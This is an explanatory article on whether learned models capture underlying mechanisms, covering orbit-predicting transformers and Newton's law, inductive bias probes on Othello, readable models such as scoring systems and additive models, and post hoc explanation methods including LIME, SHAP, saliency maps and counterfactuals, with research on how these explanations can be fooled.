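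The second test used 10,000 simulated systems and the unscaled size of the force. A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so no model could infer this force from positions alone. The researchers therefore included two true force values from each test system in the training data. They applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of the model's predictions. The search returned a different wrong law each time. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance, and another was *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). The same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples of the comparison model's predictions.

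Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned rules of thumb for different parts of the data instead of one law. The five formulas are weaker evidence for this than they look, because a search for short formulas returns one even when none fits well, and small differences between samples can then determine which one it returns. So the model may not have contained five laws of gravity. But the test does show that its force predictions did not follow Newton's law, even after fine-tuning on thousands of examples.

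### The inductive bias probe

Forces are only one quantity that depends on the mechanism, so Vafa and colleagues also wanted a general test of whether a model generalises as it would if it had learned the mechanism. When many rules fit the data, every learning method favours some of them, and this tendency is called its inductive bias. A model that has learned that only the current state of a system matters should favour rules that depend only on that state.

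Suppose that a counter starts on the first of five squares in a row, and that each move takes it right, left or nowhere. The sequence "right, right, left" (A) leaves it on square 2, and so does "right, stay, stay" (B). The sequence "right, right, stay" (C) leaves it on square 3. After training a model to predict the next move in such sequences, the researchers give each square a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 labelled sequences and ask it to label new ones. They do this 100 times, each time with new labels and a fresh copy of the model. Four imaginary rounds might go like this:

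| Round | True label of square 2 | True label of square 3 | Prediction for A (square 2) | Prediction for B (square 2) | Prediction for C (square 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first measure, respecting state, is the share of comparisons in which two sequences that end in the same state get the same prediction. The predictions for A and B match in three of four rounds, so the score is 0.75. The second, distinguishing state, is the share of comparisons in which two sequences that end in different states get different predictions. The predictions for C differ from those for A in one of four rounds and from those for B in none, so the score is 1 in 8, or 0.125. A model needs to do well on both measures, because one that always predicted 1 would get a perfect score on the first and zero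 on the second.

In this example, a model that had learned the squares perfectly would score 1 for respecting state but only 0.5 for distinguishing it, because the random labels of the two squares match half the time. The published scores use a different scale. According to the caption of the main results table, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The appendix gives the reverse, but the same sentence describes larger values as indicating a stronger bias towards the state, so the caption is probably right.

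On this scale, a transformer trained on the five-square game scored 0.483 for respecting state and 0.677 for distinguishing state, although its top prediction was always a legal move. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, scored 0.782 and 0.921. All the models did better when the game had fewer squares.

The researchers also trained models on 20 million games of Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. The training data listed only the moves, so the arrangement of discs on the board was the hidden state. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.703 for respecting the board and 0.624 for distinguishing boards.

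The models were more likely to treat two different boards alike when both allowed exactly the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced discs but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. The models had kept much of the information they needed for their original task and lost some of the rest.

The probe may understate what a model has learned. A transformer with no previous training on Othello scored 0.708 and 0.843, at least as well as one trained on Othello moves. Yet when both were then trained to predict which player had more discs on the board, the one trained on moves was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. Training on moves had evidently taught it something useful about the board that the two scores do not measure. Vafa and colleagues report that models with better probe scores also do better on new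 tasks like this, but they give the correlations without their signs, and the transformer trained on moves is a counterexample.

For orbits, where states vary continuously, the researchers used numbers instead of labels and compared the transformer with a model that was given the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states. It still did poorly in an easier version of the test that supplied two true outputs for each orbit, which could have helped it infer the masses.

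They also ran a small test on three large language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the missing forces. Most results were poor across the five solar systems tested. The prompt did not label the numbers as forces, so the models had to recognise this as well as apply Newton's law. All three had learned from text that discusses the law, so the result mainly shows that they failed to use it on unlabelled numbers.

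### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit transformer's failure to the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, like a word. The model therefore began training with no information about which bins were close together and had to learn the layout of space from the data. Liu and colleagues examined the released model and found that it had learned this layout only roughly. A circular orbit became four blurred clumps in its internal representation, and a model with such inaccurate distances will struggle to learn a law that depends on them.

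Using a simpler dataset of waves, they measured how quickly a model learns such a map. If *V* is the number of bins, *D* the amount of training data and R² the quality of the map, then

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the shortfall by about 2.5, while doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. The researchers could therefore improve the map by using fewer bins, or avoid the problem by giving the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

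Using ordinary numbers also let small errors build up when the model predicted many steps ahead from its own predictions. Eventually the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues solved this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the model learned to predict from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, the model predicted orbits more accurately than the best version that used bins.

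This model had still not learned Newton's approach. The researchers used linear probes, which test whether a weighted sum of a network's internal values matches a given quantity. In a model given 100 past positions, the probes recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. In a model given only two, the R² was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force.

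Two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's laws. Over a short interval Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends the path towards the sun. A model given only two positions cannot fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, so it needs something equivalent to the acceleration, which is proportional to the force.

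These results show that transformers can represent forces, and they suggest that Vafa's model failed partly because of its inputs. They do not show that the two-position model would have passed Vafa's tests. Finding the force inside a network with a linear probe does not show that the network would use it on a new task, and Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune their models on new tasks. Their problem was also easier, because every sun had the same mass, so the pull on a planet depended only on the planet's position. In Vafa's data the suns differed in mass. Two positions reveal where a planet is and how fast it is moving but not how strongly its sun pulls on it, so a model that saw only two positions could not have predicted those orbits accurately.

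Liu found that the model with the longer memory, which represented ellipses, also made the better long-range predictions. This strengthens Vafa's main point, because anyone choosing between the two models by accuracy would have picked the one further from Newton's law.

In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a post about the research, Ziming Liu denies that a model of the world has to include Newton's laws. People can predict the path of a flying ball without solving equations, probably by continuing a familiar curve. That is good enough for catching a ball on Earth, but it would mislead them on the Moon, where the ball would follow a different curve.

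### Later tests

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (November 2026), Christou, Kar and colleagues used a transformer of about the same size as Vafa's that also used bins, but trained it on only 100,000 orbits. They tried several ways of building in physical structure, then fine-tuned each version on 25 force values per orbit. They scored the direction of each predicted force by the cosine of its angle from the true force, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The plain model averaged 0.337. The best version, which used positions relative to the sun and an extra training objective about how each body moves over time, averaged 0.544. A single prediction with that score would be about 57 degrees off. Another version, which calculated with the distances between bodies, predicted orbits with less than half the position error of this one but did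 worse on forces.

*Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) contrasts Vafa's result with a network built on stronger assumptions, whose design represents separate bodies and the forces between each pair. Researchers could recover Newton's law from this network, but its designers had already supplied much of the answer. Models with fewer built-in assumptions seem to learn Kepler's regularities more readily than Newton's. In *JEPA-Anything* (2026), researchers compared frequencies in a predictive model's internal representation with the sizes of simulated orbits. Frequency varied with size to the power −1.4991, almost exactly the −1.5 in Kepler's third law, though the researchers knew which relation to look for.

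Sometimes a model cannot learn the underlying law because its training data fit more than one. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give the example of a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1. A force that weakens with the square of distance and a force that grows in proportion to distance can produce the same circle at the same speed, so even a perfect recording of the orbit could not distinguish them. Releasing the planet from rest at radius 2 would, because its initial acceleration would be 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second. Yuan and Liu prove that, under certain conditions, a learner can recover the law to any desired accuracy only if the available experiments can distinguish every pair of candidate laws. Ambiguous data do not explain the orbit transformer's errors about distance, because most of its training orbits were ellipses with the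 sun off-centre, whereas a force that grew in proportion to distance would have produced ellipses centred on the sun.

Language models can now choose experiments of this kind. *DiscoverPhysics* (May 2026) tests them in simulated worlds with altered laws of motion. In one world, a model used the acceleration of probes and the orbit of a ring to conclude that gravity was inversely proportional to distance rather than to its square. The judge accepted this part of the explanation but gave the whole explanation 4 out of 10.

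Systems trained to act can also succeed without an accurate internal model. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied three systems that learn to predict the effects of their actions, on simple tasks such as swinging up a pendulum. They compared the internal state that each system predicted several steps ahead with the state it inferred after observing what happened. Some systems earned high rewards even though their predictions were wrong within a few steps, and the researchers conclude that none solved its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully. They also removed the parts of one system, TD-MPC2, that had learned which actions lead to high reward, and planned with its predictions alone. When the system had been trained on camera images, this sharply reduced its performance on two of the three tasks.

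This is consistent with the theorems of Richens and colleagues, because most of these systems had learned a single task in a fixed environment. A model recovered from an agent's choices may also differ from the component that the agent's designers built to make predictions.

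## Models simple enough for a person to read

Researchers had to run special tests to find out what the X-ray networks and the orbit transformer relied on. They can avoid much of this work by fitting a model that a person can read directly, as doctors could read the asthma rule. Such a model has a restricted form, which may make it less accurate.

### Scoring systems and decision trees

A scoring system gives points for a few yes-or-no facts and converts the total into a risk. Doctors have written hundreds of them by hand. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a scoring system that the RiskSLIM algorithm learned from data to predict whether someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years. The person gets one point for having at least two prior arrests, another for at least five, one for a prior arrest under a local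 ordinance, and one for being 18 to 24 at release. They lose a point for being 40 or over.

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

These percentages follow the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + *e*^(1 − score)),

so each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none under a local ordinance, scores 2 and has a predicted risk of 73.1%.

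To find the points, RiskSLIM considers whole numbers from −10 to 10 for every available feature and minimises

average prediction loss + *λ* × (number of features with nonzero points).

The loss falls as the model gives higher probabilities to what happened, and *λ* sets how much a feature must reduce the loss to be included in the model. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression is easier, but, according to Rudin, it tends to give less accurate models.

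A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a prediction. A rule list is a tree in which every "yes" gives a prediction and every "no" leads to the next question. Rudin gives an example produced by an algorithm called CORELS. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

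Older methods build a tree by adding whichever question helps most at the time, and can end up with 200 conditions where five would do. CORELS instead finds the list of rules that minimizes the error rate plus *λ* times the number of rules. If *λ* is 0.01, a rule must cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. Checking every possible list would take too long, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out large groups of them at once. It solved this problem in under a minute, but such searches are often slow. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that the ones designed to produce the smallest models took significantly longer to train.

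### Additive models

An additive model has one curve for each feature. It reads a value off each curve and adds the values up:

prediction = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ),

where *b* is a constant. If the outcome is a probability, a further formula converts the sum, as in the scoring system above.

In the simplest case the curves are straight lines. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, fitted such a model to apartment sales in Manhattan:

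price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

A linear model that adds $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracts $260,000, values a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet at $1,516,000. This is far too much for a cramped apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms. Replacing the fixed amount per bathroom with a curve could make the third bathroom worth less than the first, but it could not make a bathroom's value depend on the number of bedrooms. The model would need an extra term for the pair of features, which people can view as a contour map. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used additive model, can include such terms.

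People can't always interpret a model's plots. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the contour maps from explainable boosting machines (EBMs) are often so irregular that practitioners cannot check them against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts every map to a single smooth hill. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as a standard additive model without pairwise terms.

When features are correlated, as breathing rate and blood oxygen are in the hospital records, a model can divide the weight between them in many ways and predict about equally well. In an additive model, one feature's curve can even slope the wrong way if the other's offsets it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team fitted a second apartment model with eight features, and it gave the total number of rooms a negative weight because that total overlaps with the counts of bedrooms and bathrooms. A reader could easily mistake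 this for evidence that buyers dislike extra rooms.

Rudin sees an advantage in having several equally accurate models, because an expert can choose the most sensible one. But an expert who picks the model that fits their existing beliefs cannot treat its curves as evidence for those beliefs.

### Concept bottleneck models

Points and curves don't help much with images, because a single pixel means almost nothing. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) writes this as *ĉ* = *g*(*x*) followed by *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*), where *x* is the image, *ĉ* the predicted concepts and *ŷ* the predicted answer.

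Suppose such a model grades arthritis from knee X-rays, with "bone spur" and "narrowed joint" among its concepts. If it wrongly reports a bone spur, a doctor can change that concept to "no" and recompute the grade with *f*. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reports accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks on its tasks, and substantial gains when people corrected the concepts. However, *g* is still a neural network that nobody can read, so a user learns which concepts led to the answer but not how the network found them in the image.

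The concepts can also carry hidden information. Their values are usually numbers between 0 and 1, and developers often train *g* and *f* together, which rewards *g* for passing on anything that improves the final answer. In the knee example, *g* might output 0.90 for "bone spur" on X-rays from one hospital and 0.99 on those from another. A doctor would read both as "yes", but *f* could use the difference to identify the hospital. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains that such leakage makes the concepts less meaningful and correcting them less effective. Developers can reduce it by training *g* and *f* separately or by allowing only the values 0 and 1. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) suggests detecting it by correcting or corrupting the concepts, which should change the answer less if information bypasses them.

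The standard method is also expensive, because people must label every concept in every training image. Some newer versions don't need these labels.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, instead of trying to explain a black box. An explanation must sometimes differ from the black box, because if the two always matched, people could use the explanation instead. The main reason to accept a black box would therefore be better accuracy, but Rudin calls it a myth that a model must be less accurate to be readable. When data come as a table of meaningful features, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well.

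Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the methods differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions significantly. In a 2018 competition to predict credit defaults, the organisers asked for a black box with an explanation, but an interpretable additive model did as well as a black box and won a prize.

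The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three-rule list above had similar error rates to COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistyped 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one error. But COMPAS does not represent complex models well, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin thinks people could probably read it if the company published it. Matching its error rates therefore does not show that three rules can match the best model learnable from the data, though Rudin also cites studies in which readable and standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

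Rudin also gives a theoretical reason, based on the Rashomon effect. If many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. In the 2025 paper on Breiman, Rudin adds that this depends on noise in the data and may not hold as well for problems with little noise. Recognising a horse in a photograph is such a problem, because the right answer is rarely in doubt.

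For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a typical sparrow, and add up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from, but a deep network still computes the similarities. Text is also difficult, because a word's meaning depends on the words around it. An additive model with one term per word would give the same score to "the patient infected the nurse" and "the nurse infected the patient".

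Recent comparisons show a larger gap on tables than Rudin described. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, selected 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates and began a public leaderboard. It ranks methods by Elo, a rating borrowed from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means an expected win on 91% of datasets. *TabPFN-3* (2026) also explains the leaderboard's measure of the remaining gap, (error − best error) / error, which is how far the best method on a dataset would reduce a given method's error. These results from November 2026 come from *TabAbax* (2026):

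| Method | Elo | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| EBM (additive model) | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% |

Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small trees, too many for anyone to read. Tabular foundation models are networks trained in advance to handle new tables. By these ratings, LightGBM should beat the additive model on about 71% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat it on about 98%. The margins are smaller than these percentages suggest. On a dataset with exactly these gaps in error, taken as 1 minus AUC, if the additive model had an AUC of 0.900, CatBoost would have about 0.905 and Kumo-Tabular about 0.917.

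Rudin's claim therefore holds up fairly well against boosted trees, which were among the strongest alternatives in 2018, but less well against foundation models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which Rudin co-wrote, overstated the case in claiming that black boxes have no performance advantage. The additive model's rating also makes readable models look slightly better than they are, because it comes from a blend of several fitted versions. A version with default settings scored 1,192.

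Averages hide large differences between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods by F1, a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and boosted trees 0.716. On another, they scored 0.476 and 0.942, while a single decision tree scored 0.844. Anyone choosing a model therefore has to measure the gap on their own data. Rudin makes a similar proposal, that organisations selling black boxes should have to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

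TabArena also leaves out datasets where conditions change between training and use. Some of the black boxes' lead could come from patterns that would fail at another hospital, and readers could not tell this from the leaderboard.

### Whether seeing the workings helps

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether readable models help the people who use them, in four experiments with 3,800 participants from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups of about 250. Four groups had a model to help them estimate apartment prices. The model used either two or eight features, and participants saw its predictions with or without its weights. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight features listed, and the researchers built the two models to give the same rounded predictions for nearly all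 of these apartments.

After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve new ones, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. They also reported slightly more confidence in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people using the eight-feature black box followed theirs. Following the model more closely would have helped, because participants' estimates were on average less accurate than its predictions.

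The last two apartments were unusual. One was a real one-bedroom with two bathrooms, which the two-feature model overpriced by $541,000. People with a model estimated its price less accurately than people without one. The other was the invented three-bathroom apartment from the example above, and people who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who saw a black box. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

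In the third experiment, 999 people estimated every price before they saw any model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting the errors. The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People who saw the weights again corrected less of the error when there was no warning, but the difference was no longer significant when there was one. This result is consistent with distraction, though it doesn't directly show what people were looking at.

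These participants were not property experts, and they all used simple linear models for a single task. In the published version, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compare the task to an old problem about a model that predicts how often people go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that a person has just broken a leg should overrule its prediction for that person. But the user has to notice the broken leg first, and a list of the model's weights may draw their attention away from it.

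Readable weights did help the researchers, who could see that the model added $350,000 for every bathroom and so knew which apartments would make it fail. The doctors on the pneumonia project found the asthma rule while inspecting the model, before anyone used it on a patient. Readability may therefore be more useful to people who check a model in advance than to people who see its weights with every decision.

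### The model's rule and the cause in the world

A person who reads the apartment model can see that another bathroom raises the predicted price by $350,000. But an owner who fit one into a small apartment could not expect buyers to pay that much more. Apartments with more bathrooms probably differed in other ways that buyers valued, and the weight on bathrooms includes the value of those differences too.

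The other designs do not establish causes either. Rudin writes that the importance of age and past crimes in a model of reoffending does not reflect a causal relationship. *FlagGAM* (2026) presents an additive model built from readable rules. It warns that the rules may reflect bias or the way the data were collected, and that users should not treat them as causal thresholds without checking them against expert knowledge. In a concept bottleneck model, the concepts need not cause the outcome being predicted. A doctor who changes "bone spur" to "no" learns how the model's grade would change, but not whether removing the spur would help the patient.

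## Explanations computed from a model after training

People can compute a post hoc explanation by running a separate procedure on a trained model. They may do this when no readable model is accurate enough, or when an organisation already uses a black box and wants to know why it produced a certain output. Many of these procedures produce feature attributions, which give each input a share of the credit for a prediction. The value of an explanation depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model computed.

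### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates a black-box model near a single case with a small linear model. To explain how a classifier labelled a text, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear model that uses only a few words, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. For images, it greys out patches instead of deleting words.

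In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ *π*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + *Ω*(*g*),

where *f* is the black box, each *z* is an altered copy, *π*(*z*) is a weight that shrinks with distance from the original, and *Ω*(*g*) is a penalty for complexity.

Suppose a model outputs 10 with no features, 16 with feature A, 12 with feature B and 24 with both. If the weight halves with each missing feature, LIME gets these results:

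| Features present | Model's output | Weight | Linear approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 24 | 1 | 23.3 |
| A only | 16 | 0.5 | 17.3 |
| B only | 12 | 0.5 | 13.3 |
| Neither | 10 | 0.25 | 7.3 |

The approximation starts at 7.3 and adds 10 for A and 6 for B. It cannot be exact, because A adds 6 to the model's output without B and 12 with B, while a linear model can add only one fixed amount for A. The result also depends on the weights. If each missing feature divided the weight by ten, the approximation would add about 11.5 for A and about 7.5 for B.

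LIME can reveal when a model relies on shortcuts. Ribeiro's team trained a classifier to distinguish online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were about atheism.

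Ribeiro and colleagues also describe cases where LIME fails. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their brownish tint, greying out patches will not reveal this, since every patch has the tint. If the model's output bends sharply even close to the original case, no linear model will match it. Users can at least measure how well the linear approximation fits the model's output on the altered copies.

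### Shapley values

LIME's credits in the example add up to 16, although the model's output rises by only 14 when both features are present. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) wanted credits that always add up to the change in the model's output. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's gain fairly among its members. A feature's Shapley value is how much the output changes when that feature is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

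| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 16 − 10 = 6 | 24 − 16 = 8 |
| B, then A | 24 − 12 = 12 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Average | 9 | 5 |

A gets 9 and B gets 5, which add up to 14. The general formula for the credit of feature *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where *F* is the set of all features, *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* are present, and the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features it is always 1/2, so A gets ½ × 6 + ½ × 12 = 9.

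SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, gives each feature credit for a prediction using Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only additive attribution with three properties: the credits add up to the output, an absent feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. Computing the values exactly is usually impractical, so SHAP normally estimates them from a sample. The 46 findings in the pneumonia records, for example, would form about 70 trillion combinations.

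A's credit of 9 is its share under a fair division, not the effect of adding A, which is never 9 in this example. Someone who wants to know how the model's output would change without A should compare 24 with 12.

### What replaces a missing feature

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so any method that removes a feature must replace it with something. The apartment model from the previous section adds $350,000 per bathroom. For a three-bathroom apartment, an explanation attributes $700,000 to the bathrooms if it uses a one-bathroom apartment for comparison, but $350,000 if it uses a two-bathroom apartment. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) classifies 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, which aspect of the model's behaviour they analyse, and how they summarise each feature's influence.

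Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that this choice can give credit to a feature the model ignores. Their model outputs *y*² and ignores *x*. In nearly all records, *x* is 1 and *y* is 1 or 2 equally often, so the average output is about 2.5. In one rare kind of record, *x* and *y* are both 5, so the output is 25.

When only some features are present, Lundberg and Lee define the output as the model's average output over cases that share those features' values. Only the rare kind of record has *x* equal to 5, so fixing *x* at 5 raises the average from 2.5 to 25. Whichever feature is added first therefore gets all 22.5 points of credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 11.25. A method that instead changes *x* to 1 and leaves *y* alone gives *x* no credit, because the output stays at 25.

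The same thing happened when Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to real data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of ten measurements, but the averaging method still gave credit to the other seven. An auditor checking that a model does not use race could draw the wrong conclusion from such credits. The credits do show how much a feature's value reveals about the model's likely output.

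Changing one feature at a time avoids this problem but creates unrealistic cases. For example, raising a pregnant patient's age to 80 creates a patient no hospital has on record, so the model's output for that patient may mean very little.

### Gradient saliency maps

Saliency maps for images often start from the gradient, the rate at which the score for a label changes as a pixel changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the brightness of each point in the map for a grey image as

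*M* = | ∂*S* / ∂*I* |,

where *S* is the score for the label and *I* is the value of the pixel. For a colour image, they took the largest value across the colour channels. A single backward pass through the network, like the one used in training, gives the gradient for every pixel. The map shows which pixels would affect the score most if they changed slightly.

A gradient can miss the effect of a larger change. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as a pixel brightens from black to mid-grey, then stays at 1 as the pixel turns white. For a white pixel, the gradient is zero, yet turning the pixel black would wipe out the score. Integrated gradients, another method, addresses this by adding up the gradients on a straight path from a baseline image *b* to the actual image *x*:

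credit for pixel *i* = (*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*b* + *α*(*x* − *b*)) / ∂*xᵢ* d*α*.

With a black baseline, the white pixel now gets a credit of 1. But the baseline matters here too, because a black pixel gets no credit when *xᵢ* − *bᵢ* is zero. A very dark mole could therefore get almost no credit in an explanation of a skin cancer diagnosis.

Even an accurate map shows only which parts of an image the model is sensitive to. In an example from Rudin, the maps for the labels "husky" and "flute" were almost identical for the same photograph of a dog.

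### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling people what would have changed a decision. For example, a bank could tell an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered one if their income had been £45,000. The applicant can use this to understand the decision, contest it if the bank has the wrong income, or plan what to do next, without needing to know how the model works.

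A computer finds the counterfactual by looking for an altered case *x*′ that minimises

*λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′),

where *y*′ is the desired output and *d* measures the distance from the real case *x*. The search raises *λ* until the output is close enough to *y*′.

The choice of distance can change the advice completely. Wachter's team trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their score on the LSAT, the entrance test. They then asked what would have given each student an average prediction. These are the results for one student with a below-average prediction:

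| Distance measure | Grade average | LSAT score |
|---|---|---|
| (Student's actual record) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared differences | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, scaled by how much each feature varies | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled in a similar way | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The first measure yields a recommended grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4, because it counts a change of one grade point the same as a change of one LSAT point. The last measure tends to change as few features as possible, which makes the result easier to explain.

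With the last measure, the counterfactuals for the two Black students among the five examples changed their race to white and raised their LSAT scores. This was evidence that the predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students did not change their race, but Wachter and colleagues warn against concluding that race was irrelevant to those students' predictions, because a counterfactual describes only some of the features on which a decision depends.

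Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual about it, but a claim about what would have happened in the world requires a causal model. The bank's statement assumes that only income changes. An applicant who reached £45,000 by changing jobs might still be refused if the model also used time with the current employer as an input. Wachter's team leave out such causal links because accurate causal models are difficult to build and explain.

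### Saliency maps of scrambled networks

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing networks' weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back. Maps made from plain gradients changed substantially, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer. But maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on its way back through the network, hardly changed. The same was true of maps from Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with guided backpropagation.

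They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the label for each image. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten 0, as though the network had learned to recognise the digit.

The results for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. After they scrambled many layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, but the pattern of positive and negative credits no longer resembled the original. The outline survives because the method multiplies gradients by the image. Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model, produced pictures that closely resembled some saliency maps. People who trust a map because it highlights the bird may therefore be relying on an outline that comes from the photograph rather than the model.

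*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenges these tests. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), it objects that the results depend on the images used, and guided backpropagation passes a revised test in which images contain several objects or parts of objects. The objection is reasonable, since maps of a picture with one object may all trace that object. But a map that stays the same after the network has lost everything it learned is still unsuitable for finding faults in that network. Passing the original test doesn't show that a map is accurate either, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. Researchers now use the original test to check new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

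### Making a biased model look innocent

LIME and SHAP both explain a model using its outputs for altered cases, many of which look unlike any real person's record. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this by building a classifier that discriminates by race or gender on real records but not on the altered ones. In tests on data about reoffending, crime and credit, the explanations of such classifiers mostly pointed to harmless features. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence.

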